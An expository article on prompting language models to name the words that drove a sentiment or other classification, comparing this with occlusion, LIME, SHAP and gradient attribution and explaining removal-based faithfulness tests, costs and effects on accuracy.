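# Asking a language model which input words drove its classification, and whether the answer is faithful

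## What it means to ask a model for its key words

A large language model can sort texts into categories without being trained for that task. The user describes the categories and provides a text, and the model returns a label. In the same request, the user can also ask which few words of the text most influenced the label. Asking the model for these key words in plain language is called direct prompting. The resulting list is one kind of self-explanation, which is any explanation of a model's output written by the same model. Direct prompting takes little computation and works on models available only through a company's paid interface.

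In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a one-sentence review that begins "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject" and goes on to say that viewers experience it as they watch. They asked for a 1 (positive) or a 0 (negative), a confidence between 0 and 1, and the three most significant words. ChatGPT replied "1, 0.8, rhythms, experience, watch".

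The reply looks reasonable, but Huang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to score every word in the same review. This time "watch" got 0.4, below "inside" at 0.6 and "film" and "subject" at 0.5. The three highest-scoring words were "rhythms", "inside" and "experience". The scored list also left out the third and last "you" in the review. They caution that changing the prompt in effect changes the model, so the second list does not refute the first, but it does raise doubt about what either list represents.

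### How a prompted model arrives at a label

A language model of this kind computes one thing over and over: a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens so far. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

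Classification by prompting is one such step. The instructions and the review make up the tokens so far, and the model computes how probable "1" and "0" are as the next one. Huang and colleagues set ChatGPT to pick the most probable token every time, and here that was "1". The "1" then joined the context, and the model went on to produce "0.8" and after that "rhythms". For this reply the product comes to

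P(reply | prompt) = P(label | prompt) · P(confidence | prompt, label) · P(words | prompt, label, confidence)

The last factor is the key-word list, which the same weights produce in further rounds of prediction, on a context that already contains the label. Those rounds can in principle draw on traces of the earlier one, because attention, which moves information between positions in the text, reads the representations stored at earlier positions. But the procedure doesn't require the model to use those traces when it lists key words. The model may be just as likely to list words that would ordinarily justify a "1" for a review like this one as the words that actually led to it. The 0.8 is also text that ChatGPT wrote, so it may differ from the probability that the model computed for the token "1", which Huang and colleagues could not see.

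They had no way to see it because ChatGPT is a black-box model, so its users see inputs and outputs but no weights, gradients or activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its output). Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) use the term more loosely in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. They call language models black boxes because people do not understand how the inner workings produce the predictions, which is also true of models with published weights. Here the term refers only to access, so a model whose weights anyone can download is not a black box.

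### Scoring the input words

Feature attribution is the older and more formal way to ask which words mattered. It scores each input word by how much it contributed to the output. The score usually has a sign, which shows whether the word counted for or against the label. A key-word list is a coarser version that gives k words without their scores.

The simplest attribution method is occlusion, which removes one word and records how the prediction changes. Huang and colleagues define the score of a word w in a text x as

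a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

where f is the model's prediction as a number. Occlusion needs only outputs, one for the full text and one more for each word. Its weakness shows in a series of deletions that Huang and colleagues ran on the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." ChatGPT's number for the full sentence was 0.90. Without "ever" it was still 0.90, so the occlusion score of "ever" is exactly 0. Deleting "greatest" as well brought the number down only to 0.80, where it stayed through two further deletions, until the researchers took out "One" and it fell to 0.50. On that reckoning "One" mattered three times as much as "greatest", which probably reflects how little of the sentence remained by then more than anything about the word. Across their sample the occlusion score was exactly 0 for 54.5% of words when ChatGPT gave the label first, and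 for 82.6% when it wrote the explanation first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a missing word much as a human reader would.

Words also work in combination, and single deletions miss this. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes many random subsets of words and collects the model's prediction for each mutilated text. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, with one weight per word, by minimising

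Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z runs over the altered texts, g is the linear model, and π gives more weight to texts closer to the original. The user also sets a limit K on how many words may have a nonzero weight, so LIME also produces a short list of words. It requires only the classifier's outputs, but a great many of them.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The score of word i averages the difference that the word makes when it joins each possible subset S of the other words:

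φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

To see how Shapley values differ from occlusion, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's positivity is 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". Occlusion gives "not" a score of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and "bad" a score of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it counts "bad" as a positive word. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of its effect when added to the empty text (−0.1) and when added to "bad" (0.6), which is 0.25. For "bad" it is the average of −0.4 and 0.3, or −0.05. The two Shapley values add up to 0.2, the difference in positivity between the full text and the empty one, while the occlusion scores add up to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-word effects, only Shapley values satisfy this adding-up property together with two other natural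 conditions. Computing them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the words. The 17-word film review has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, subsets, so in practice Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by a weighted linear regression on a sample of them. Like LIME, it needs only the model's outputs.

Instead of deleting words, gradient-based attribution takes the derivative of the label's score with respect to the vector that represents each token. A large derivative means that a small change to that vector would change the score a lot. Ferrando and colleagues note that raw gradients can saturate, meaning they can be close to zero where the output has flattened out, even if the word contributed a lot to that output. Variants such as integrated gradients therefore add up the derivative along a path from a neutral input to the real one. For a prompted classifier, the method differentiates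 the score of the label token, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) works through a case where that token is "Negative". These methods need access to the model's weights, so Huang and colleagues had to rule them out for ChatGPT. Three years later, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding gradients with proprietary interfaces.

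### Faithful lists and plausible lists

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for judging any of these outputs. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process that produced the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often confused the two, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model. They suggest this may be the worst case, since the judge would act on reasons that the model never used.

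A list of key words can be faithful to a classifier even if it looks implausible to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of the message header. These words make no sense as reasons why a text is about atheism, but the list appears largely faithful to the classifier. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Few readers would have objected to a list of "God", "belief" and "evidence" for the same message, but it would have hidden the fact that the classifier relied on headers.

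Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also observe that a system that learns to write explanations from human examples may not be faithful, because such training rewards plausibility. They had in mind a separate component added to a classifier, but Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, extend the concern to chat models, whose training on human text and human feedback makes them good at sounding right. Their example is a model that labels "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and highlights "boring". Any reader would have picked the same word, so the highlighting alone is weak evidence about the model.

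Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails. They also report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind scoring words separately, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The phrase "not bad" violates the independence assumption, and presumably most sarcasm does too. Even the best list of k words can therefore leave out how the words combined.

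### Behaviour and internal computation

The definition of faithfulness does not specify what counts as the model's reasoning process, so people who call a key-word list "faithful" may mean either of two things. They may mean that changing the named words changes the label, a claim about behaviour that anyone with access to the model's inputs and outputs can check. Or they may mean that the list accurately describes the model's internal computation, the activations and operations that turned the review into a "1", which is much harder to check.

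Neither claim implies the other. A person who had never used the model could read the earlier "boring" review, name "boring", and very likely be right that replacing the word would flip the label. Their list would pass the behavioural check without being based on anything inside the model, and the model's own list might also come from general knowledge of which words make a review negative. Conversely, if a review contains both "boring" and "dull" and the model uses both, deleting "boring" may change nothing because "dull" suffices. A list that named "boring" would still be right about the computation.

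Researchers disagree about how much the behavioural check can prove. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests that edit the input and watch the output measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. They hold that a faithful explanation must pass such a test but that passing does not make it faithful, since the pathways that produce the answer and the explanation might not share parameters. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if an edit to the input shifts the model's output, the model's reasoning does depend on the edited part in that context. An explanation can then be scored on whether it reflects that dependence.

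The reply seems right about dependence, which is a fact about the model and is what many users want to know, such as someone checking whether a classifier reacts to a customer's name. But it does not address the point about pathways. An experiment can show that the label depends on "boring" without showing whether the model listed "boring" because of that dependence. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes up this second question directly, starting from the premise that prompted explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

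### The baseline and the complaint against it

In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) make the practical case for direct prompting. They work at American Express and write for businesses that pay for each call to a black-box model and want, among other things, an auditable record of how the text drove the label. They estimate that SHAP and LIME take 100 to 1,000 calls for each classified text. Direct prompting can take one, with the label and the top k words in the same reply. They also raise the standard objection that direct prompting "totally ignores the internal mechanism of the LLM".

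The complaint that prompting ignores the model's internal mechanism also applies to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work from outputs alone. Even a gradient, which needs the weights, measures how the output responds to the input and does not describe the steps in between. These methods differ from direct prompting because they compute each score from the model's outputs on altered texts or from its derivatives, so even crude scores depend on the model's behaviour. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* makes a similar distinction, separating prompted self-explanation from attribution because it justifies an output without isolating the inputs that influenced it. When ChatGPT named "rhythms", "experience" and "watch", it had seen the full review once and no altered versions. Its list amounts to a guess about what would happen if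 those words were different, which can be checked by changing them.

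## How to ask for the words, and what it costs

Tan and colleagues used two sentences to ask GPT-4o for key words. The first told it to classify a review as "positive" or "negative" and give the top three "words that led to you [sic] decision". The second told it to output only the label, followed by the three words. Other researchers have asked for the words before the label or in a later turn, requested a score for every word, or let the model choose how many words to list. These choices affect what the list could reveal about the classification. Some also make the list harder for a program to read, or may make the label less accurate.

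### Label first or words first

Huang and colleagues tried both orders on ChatGPT, with the label before the list of words and after it. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so the list can influence the label only if it comes first. Even then, the model still has the whole review in its context and need not base the label on the words it has listed.

For the review about "rhythms", ChatGPT named the same three words in the same order both times. Only its confidence changed, from 0.8 with the label first to 0.9 with the words first. Whether the label came first seems to have mattered more when Huang and colleagues asked for a score between −1 and 1 for every word. In a review that praised a film as a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when the scores came first and 0.8 when the label came first. Perhaps, after writing "positive", ChatGPT scored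 the words as support for that label, but one example can't establish this.

The order also limits how a researcher can phrase the question. Huang and colleagues could ask how important each word "was to your classification" when the label came first. When the words came first, the model had not classified anything yet, so they asked only for the importance of each word.

Many recent models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, so it matters less whether the reply gives the label or the words first. The model may already have considered the words and chosen a label in the hidden reasoning.

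### The same reply, a follow-up or a new session

Asking for the label and the words in one reply takes only one model call, but the request for words is then part of the prompt and may change the label. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking small open models (Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters) for only a label first. In the next turn they asked for "the most important phrase influencing your assessment". Because the model had already given its label, the second question could not change it. The first turn also stays in the context, so traces of the classification remain available to the model.

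Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked for the words in a new session. Their prompt included the text but not the label, and didn't mention that the model had classified it. Any connection between the words the model lists and its earlier classification must therefore come from the weights that the two sessions share. Madsen and colleagues note that shared weights could let the model simulate its own classification, but that a model might also produce consistent explanations without doing so, if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains.

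The researcher can also supply the label in a separate prompt. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave models a short biography and asked for the key words that indicate why the person "is described as" a nurse, a surgeon or another medical professional. They filled in the model's own prediction when testing faithfulness, but the correct answer when comparing the model's words with those that people had marked. In the comparison, a model that had misclassified the text therefore had to justify a label it never gave. This must have happened often on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second, because open models without further training got only about a third of the pairs right, which is chance level.

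Strictly speaking, even a list of words given in the same reply as the classification applies only to the prompt that produced it. Huang and colleagues wanted to compare ChatGPT's short lists with its word-by-word scores, which came from a different prompt. They saw no way around the mismatch, so they treated the short lists as the work of an outside explainer.

### A bare list or a score for every word

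Signed scores can give more detail than a list, but Huang and colleagues had trouble getting them in a consistent format until they asked for pairs in Python notation. They then worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, which is one reason they also tried the plain request for three words.

ChatGPT gave many words in a sentence the same score, so the scores are less informative than they look. The average sentence had 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 distinct values per sentence when it wrote the scores first and 5.69 when it wrote the label first. In a review that praised a film for combining entertainment with education, it gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each, "Offers" and "rare" 0.5 each, and every other word 0. "Offers" and "rare" therefore tie for third place in a list of the top three words, and Huang and colleagues broke such ties at random.

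Huang and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught ChatGPT to answer as a person would, and few people would score a word at 0.6423. When they put worked examples with finer scores into the prompt, ChatGPT copied from the examples. It gave "great" 0.825, the same score "great" had in an example, and it gave 0.033 to 15 of the 24 words in the new sentence, including "absolute" and "top". Because the extra decimal places added nothing, they went back to asking without examples.

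The sign of a score can be unreliable too. Huang and colleagues defined −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive. ChatGPT called one review negative with a confidence of 0.8, yet gave none of its words a score below zero. The highest were "animation" at 0.6, "Japanese" at 0.5 and "challenge" at 0.4. ChatGPT may have scored importance regardless of direction, but we can't tell from the reply. A program that interpreted the signs as defined would report only positive evidence for a negative label.

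A column of decimals also gives the impression that the model calculated them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares how three models described their own explanations of whether two records describe the same thing. It rates Claude's descriptions as the most transparent, because Claude neither claimed to have run a formal attribution algorithm nor contradicted itself between cases. Since a model can be rated well partly for not claiming to have run an algorithm, such claims seem to be a real hazard.

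### How many words to ask for

The simplest approach is to ask for a fixed number of words, k. Tan and colleagues asked for one, two or three words from Amazon reviews (10.86 words on average) and film-review sentences (17.76), and for three or five words from full film reviews (213.28). Three words make up 28% of the average Amazon review but 1.4% of the average full film review, so the same k is a much stricter limit on a longer text.

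Huang and colleagues let k grow with the length of the sentence. For a sentence of L words they print the rule

k = min(1, ⌊L/5⌋)

where the brackets mean rounding down. As printed, this gives one word for any sentence of five words or more and none for anything shorter. But their own example requests three words from a 17-word review, and 17/5 rounded down is 3. They presumably meant max rather than min, which would give a fifth of the words but always at least one. For a 213-word review that rule would produce a list of 42 words, which is hardly a summary.

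Fayyaz and colleagues compared three ways of setting k. The first asked for a fixed share of the text, based on training data (20% for the sentence pairs and 13% for the biographies). The second asked for as many words as people had marked in the same text, and the third left the number open. Matching the human count requires text that people have already marked, so it is mainly useful in research. They measured overlap with the human choices by the F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra words. When they told GPT-4 Turbo how many words to name, rather than leaving the number open, its score rose from 47 to 55 on the sentence pairs and from 52 to 59 on the biographies. Some of the apparent disagreement about which words matter therefore came from the model naming a different number of words than people had marked.

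Leaving k open creates the opposite problem when researchers test a list by masking its words. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Fayyaz and colleagues found that masking an open-ended list changed the label for 77% of sentence pairs, compared with 41% when they capped the list at a fifth of the text. Masking a longer list tends to change more labels whether or not the words were well chosen, so two methods are comparable only at the same k.

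Madsen and colleagues let the model decide how many words to list, asking for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". For a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly, Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst". When Madsen and colleagues blanked out both words, the model still called the review negative, so the list was too short to meet the prompt's condition. The rest of the review, which complained that an Australian story seemed to take place in America and that its hero had the wrong accent, was apparently enough for the model to classify it.

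### What the wording asks about

Some of these requests are about the model, and others are only about the text. Tan and colleagues asked which words led to the model's decision, and Randl and colleagues asked which phrase influenced its assessment. Madsen and colleagues asked in their standard prompt for the words that matter "for determining the sentiment", which a reader could identify from the review alone.

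In their short-list prompts, Huang and colleagues asked for the most significant words "ranked from the most positive sentiment to the least positive". For a positive review, this is roughly the same as asking for the words behind the label, but for a negative review it puts the words that count against the label first. A model that followed the instruction exactly could then return a list that is useless as an explanation, and a low score on a faithfulness test would be partly due to the prompt.

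It is less clear whether a model treats these as different questions. Madsen and colleagues asked in some prompts what "you" would need to determine the sentiment, and in others what "a human" would need. For the Ned Kelly review, Llama 2 named "awful" and "worst" every time, and the change of wording made little difference across their datasets. They consider this a good result, since users phrase questions in many ways and a model should be robust to that. But if a model gives the same answer about itself as about people in general, its answer about itself may contain nothing specific to it. The result cannot show whether this is the case, because the model and a human reader may well rely on the same words in film reviews.

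Other attempts to find a better wording have had mixed results. Fayyaz and colleagues compared a detailed prompt with a short one, and neither was consistently better. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* covers newer models, including ChatGPT-5. In its tests, the prompting strategy could affect how stable the attributions were, but it did not consistently bring them closer to the features the same model changed when asked to reverse the answer. Small changes of phrasing therefore seem unlikely to fix a poor list of words.

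Almost all these prompts assume that the cause of the label is in the text, but sometimes it is not. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the sentence pairs, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B changed fewer than 3% of their labels. The two models were evidently responding mostly to the instructions, which name the possible labels. In that situation, no list of words from the text could be right, so Fayyaz and colleagues also tried a prompt that let the model name words from the instructions.

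### Turning the reply into words of the text

Before a program can test a list of words or highlight them for a reader, it has to find each one in the original text. The first obstacle is the reply's format. Llama 2 often began with "Sure!" and an introductory sentence, and it capitalized "Awful" where the review had "awful". Madsen and colleagues received bullet points in some replies and commas in others. They extracted the answers with simple rules and then checked every extraction by hand. Fayyaz and colleagues asked for vertical bars between the words and sometimes got commas, but each model was consistent enough that they could write a separate parser for it.

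A harder problem arises when the model names a word that isn't in the text. In their longer prompt, Fayyaz and colleagues told models to copy the key words "verbatim from the text". Their shorter prompt lacks that instruction. In one example that used it, Mistral 7B explained why a biography described a nurse and listed "nurse" and "provides" among the key words, though neither appears in the biography as printed in the paper. The model probably changed "providing", which does appear, to "provides", and probably took "nurse" from the prompt, which included it as the label.

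Such failures can leave few usable words. In one experiment, Fayyaz and colleagues trained models further on the classification tasks, then counted how many of the requested words they could mask. When they asked Llama 2 7B for one word from a biography, the average was 0.2, so about four replies in five contained no usable word. When they asked it for ten words from a sentence pair, the average was 7.4. These were small models, and training them to output labels may have made them worse at following other instructions. Larger and newer models probably do better, but a user should still count the replies that fail, because silently dropping them would make the method look more reliable than it is.

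Models also return phrases when the prompt asks for words. In one sentence pair, the first sentence had five children playing and the second had ten, and people had marked "Five" and "ten" as the words that make the two contradict each other. When Fayyaz and colleagues asked for two words, Mistral 7B returned "Five children" and "ten children". Splitting these phrases gives a program four words instead of two, and rejecting them leaves it with none.

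For the same pair, Llama 3 8B named "children" and "playing". Both words occur in both sentences, and the list does not show which occurrence it refers to. Randl and colleagues always took the first occurrence, which can be the wrong one. One of their reviews mentions "Hints" that the film could be a blast and then adds, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 quoted the whole second sentence, so the rule worked. If it had answered only "hints", a search that ignored capitals would have matched the hopeful first sentence instead. Masking every occurrence avoids this mistake but also tests words that the answer may not refer to.

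Negation can make word scores misleading even when every word matches. One review in Huang and colleagues' sample says that it is "never a good sign" when the star of a film spends all of it in a coma. ChatGPT labelled the review negative and scored "never" at −0.5, "good" at 0.8, "sign" at 0.6 and "coma" at −0.7. The largest score by absolute value in this explanation of a negative label therefore belongs to "good", because the score reflects the word's usual meaning rather than its meaning in the phrase. Asking for phrases, as Randl and colleagues did, keeps "never a good sign" together but doesn't show which part of it mattered. In one of their longer prompts, Tan and colleagues asked the model to leave out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). This could make the problem worse, because many standard lists of stop words include "not" and "no".

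### Calls, tokens and money

Direct prompting needs one call per text. Occlusion tests every word separately, so it needs 19 calls for an 18-word sentence and 214 for a 213-word review. With LIME, the user chooses the number of calls. The standard Python package uses 5,000 altered texts by default. Huang and colleagues reduced this to ten per token, or 183 on average, and a single explanation still took them about 20 minutes. At that speed, explaining 10,000 sentences one after another would take 139 days.

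What a batch costs depends on the tokens as well as the number of calls:

cost = texts × calls per text × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the dollar amounts in the table below are based on assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The other assumptions are four tokens for every three words, 60 tokens of instructions, ten output tokens for a label plus three words, and one for a label alone. Counting the altered texts at full length keeps the calculation simple but overstates the cost, especially for LIME.

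| Method | Calls, 18-word sentence | Calls, 213-word review | 10,000 sentences | 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | 1 | $1 | $4 |
| Direct prompting, with the check that Tan and colleagues use | 3 | 3 | $4 | $25 |
| Occlusion | 19 | 214 | $17 | $747 |
| LIME, ten altered texts per word | 183 | 2,130 | $163 | $7,434 |
| LIME, package default | 5,000 | 5,000 | $4,450 | $17,450 |

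The cost gap is largest for long texts, because occlusion needs more calls and each call is longer. For short sentences and a cheap model, occlusion may be affordable. Ten thousand sentences cost $17 on these assumptions, and explaining a sample of a few hundred would cost well under a dollar.

The second row includes the cost of checking the list. Tan and colleagues do this with two more calls. They mask the named words and have the model fill the gaps so as to reverse the label, then have it classify the result. On long reviews, this check costs more than five times as much as the list, mostly because the model writes out the entire review again in the first call, at the higher price for output. Deleting the words and classifying what remains takes only one extra call, with a one-word answer.

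Even a single call takes more computing time than a label alone, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. Madsen and colleagues recorded the computing time for 25,000 film reviews. Llama 2 70B needed about 10 hours to classify them and 275 hours for the runs that produced the key-word lists, or 27 times as long. On other models and datasets, the ratio ranged from under 3 to 49. Their prompt set no limit on the number of words, and some models added explanations although the prompt told them not to. Asking for a fixed number of words in a strict output format reduces the computing time. Asking for a score for every word increases it, since the reply for a 213-word review then has 213 entries instead of three or five.

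Hidden reasoning can cost more than everything else in the reply, because providers usually bill it as output even though the user does not see it. Assuming 500 hidden tokens per answer, each call costs another $0.0025 at the prices above. For 10,000 texts, this adds $25 to direct prompting, which would otherwise cost $1 to $4. It adds $475 to occlusion on 10,000 short sentences, and $125,000 to LIME at its default setting. If the provider allows it, turning reasoning off or limiting it saves the most when there are many calls, but the user is then explaining a classifier that may behave differently from the original.

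Occlusion takes even more computation when it is compared fairly with a list. Huang and colleagues argue that the two must use the same prompt, so they had ChatGPT write a complete explanation for every altered sentence and then discarded it. If the prompt asks for the label first, a program can avoid most of this extra text by stopping the reply after the label, but if the words come first, the model has to write a full list each time before it gets to the label.

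### What happens to the accuracy of the label

Asking for an explanation may also make the classification worse. Huang and colleagues measured ChatGPT's accuracy on the same 100 film-review sentences with five prompts.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 92% |
| Label first, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then the label | 85% |
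| Label first, then the top words | 83% |
| Top words first, then the label | 80% |

On 100 sentences, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and one of 80% has a standard error of 4. The 12-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about two and a half times its own standard error, if the runs count as independent samples, so it is probably real. The 4-point gap between the first two rows is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance. So could the 3-point gap between the two orders, which is a difference of three sentences.

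Huang and colleagues suggest that a model does worse when it has to predict from a list of word scores, because such a list cannot represent how a reader judges sentiment. This could explain a loss only when the explanation comes before the label. When the label came first, ChatGPT had not yet written an explanation, so any real loss must come from the instructions. These differed in more than the request for words. The prompts for scores also told ChatGPT to ignore whether the sentence made sense, and the prompt for the label alone did not.

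Later models seem to lose little or no accuracy when they are also asked for the words. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on samples of 100 reviews from each of three datasets, asking for either the label alone or the label followed by the top words. Accuracy was identical in four of the six comparisons and differed by 2 points in the other two, once in each direction. Their samples are as small as those of Huang and colleagues, and the reviews were easy for these models, which got at least 94% right throughout. Asking for the words might still lower accuracy on a harder task.

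How much a drop in accuracy matters depends on how the labels are used. If the full drop from 92% to 80% held for a batch of 10,000 texts, 1,200 more labels would be wrong. A user can prevent any such loss by asking for the label alone and then for the words in a follow-up turn, as Randl and colleagues did, but this requires a second call for each text.

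## How to test whether the named words matter

A list of key words implies that, without those words, the model would be less sure of its label or would choose another. Removal tests check this by taking the words out and having the model classify the text again. The results are hard to interpret because a label can change for reasons unrelated to the named words, and it can stay the same even when words that caused it are removed.

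### Deleting the words or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined two common measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark for classifiers that mark the evidence for their labels. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the marked words are gone. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Huang and colleagues adapted both to lists of k words:

comprehensiveness at k = f(x) − f(x without the k words)

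sufficiency at k = f(x) − f(the k words alone)

Here f is the model's confidence in the label it gave to the full text. A good list of words has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without them. Despite the name, it should have low sufficiency, close to zero, because the model stays about as confident when it sees only those words. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words.

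A third measure ignores the size of the drop and records only whether the label changed:

label flip at k = 1 if exactly one of f(x) and f(x without the k words) is above 0.5, otherwise 0

The label-flip rate is the average over a batch of texts. Huang and colleagues deleted words from "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever," and the results show how the formulas work.

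| Words deleted | ChatGPT's number | Comprehensiveness | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| "ever" | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "ever", "greatest" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same and "family-oriented" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same and "fantasy-adventure" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same and "One" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |

A list of "ever" and "greatest" gets a comprehensiveness of only 0.10 and no label flip, although "greatest" is the obvious reason to call the review positive. The label flips three deletions later, when ChatGPT wrote 0.50, which the formula counts as a flip because it is not above 0.5. ChatGPT kept writing 0.50 until only a comma remained, so this seems to have been its answer when the text gave no evidence of sentiment. Comprehensiveness on this sentence could therefore hardly exceed 0.40 unless the leftover words happened to sound negative.

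The series has no score for "greatest ever" alone, so we can't calculate that list's sufficiency. But we can calculate it for the words left after a deletion. "One of the movies" still got 0.80, so the list "One", "of", "the" and "movies" has a sufficiency of 0.10, which is close to the ideal of zero even though none of those words expresses praise.

The measures can also give conflicting results. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations that flip the label with the fewest deletions may have the worst sufficiency. One possible reason is that deleting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, even though "not" alone isn't enough to classify the sentence.

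The score also depends on k, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged over several list lengths. They deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the drops, including a drop of zero for no deletion. For the table, the same kind of average over zero to four deletions is (0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.06. Averaging this way requires a ranking of the words, and a model that lists words in some order may not intend that order as a ranking.

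Anyone who uses the model's stated numbers should also check what they measure. Huang and colleagues' prompts asked for confidence in the chosen label, but the label-flip formula makes sense only if f measures how positive the review is. ChatGPT may have mixed the two. It gave 0.00 to a review that begins "A hideous, confusing spectacle", which looks like a positivity score, but 0.70 to one complaining that a story "flattens instead of sharpens", which looks more like confidence in a negative label. It is safer to take the label from the reply and use the number only for the size of the drop.

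### Checking whether the model can still answer

Madsen and colleagues designed their self-consistency check to avoid confidence scores. A program replaces every named word with "[REDACTED]" and sends the result to the model in a new session, so the earlier conversation cannot influence the answer. The prompt explains that the marker stands for missing words and allows the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". The model receives the same prompt for the original text. A list of named words passes if the model can no longer classify the redacted text, and the faithfulness score is the share of lists that pass.

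This standard is demanding because the model had to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A list with two of the three decisive words fails, even if both mattered. A model that switches from "positive" to "negative" when the listed words are removed has presumably failed too, because it still gives a sentiment. Anyone who uses this check has to decide in advance how to count such switches and "neutral" answers.

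The result depends on how willing the model is to guess. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with words removed, so they instructed it to do its best. Madsen and colleagues instead treated this reluctance as a sign that the removed words mattered. The same list of words could well fail the test when the model is told to do its best and pass when the prompt offers "unknown" as an answer. A very cautious model might answer "unknown" whenever it sees three redactions, whichever words are missing.

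Madsen and colleagues regard failures as less informative than passes, since a different prompt or another sample might have produced a better list. They also kept only texts that the model had originally classified correctly, so the score doesn't cover explanations of wrong labels, which are often what a user most wants to understand.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a version closer to the label-flip rate. They kept the new session and the "[REDACTED]" marker, but counted a list as faithful if the label changed. They compared only lists of the same length. They also excluded replies that broke the format, such as those naming a word missing from the text, because failing to follow instructions is a different fault from naming the wrong word.

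### Letting the model rewrite the text

To measure the decision-changing rate, Tan and colleagues also mask the named words, but they then have the model fill the gaps. They prompt it to replace each mask with a word or short phrase that reverses the overall sentiment, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing else. The model then classifies the new review. The decision-changing rate is the share of texts whose label changes.

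Refilling has an advantage over deletion because the classifier gets a fluent review with no gaps. But it tests whether the model can find some replacement that reverses the label, rather than what happens when the word is absent. Suppose the review is "The acting was dull" and the list contains only "The". If the model may replace it with a short phrase, it can write "Nobody could say that the acting was dull". The list would then pass, although "The" had nothing to do with the original label.

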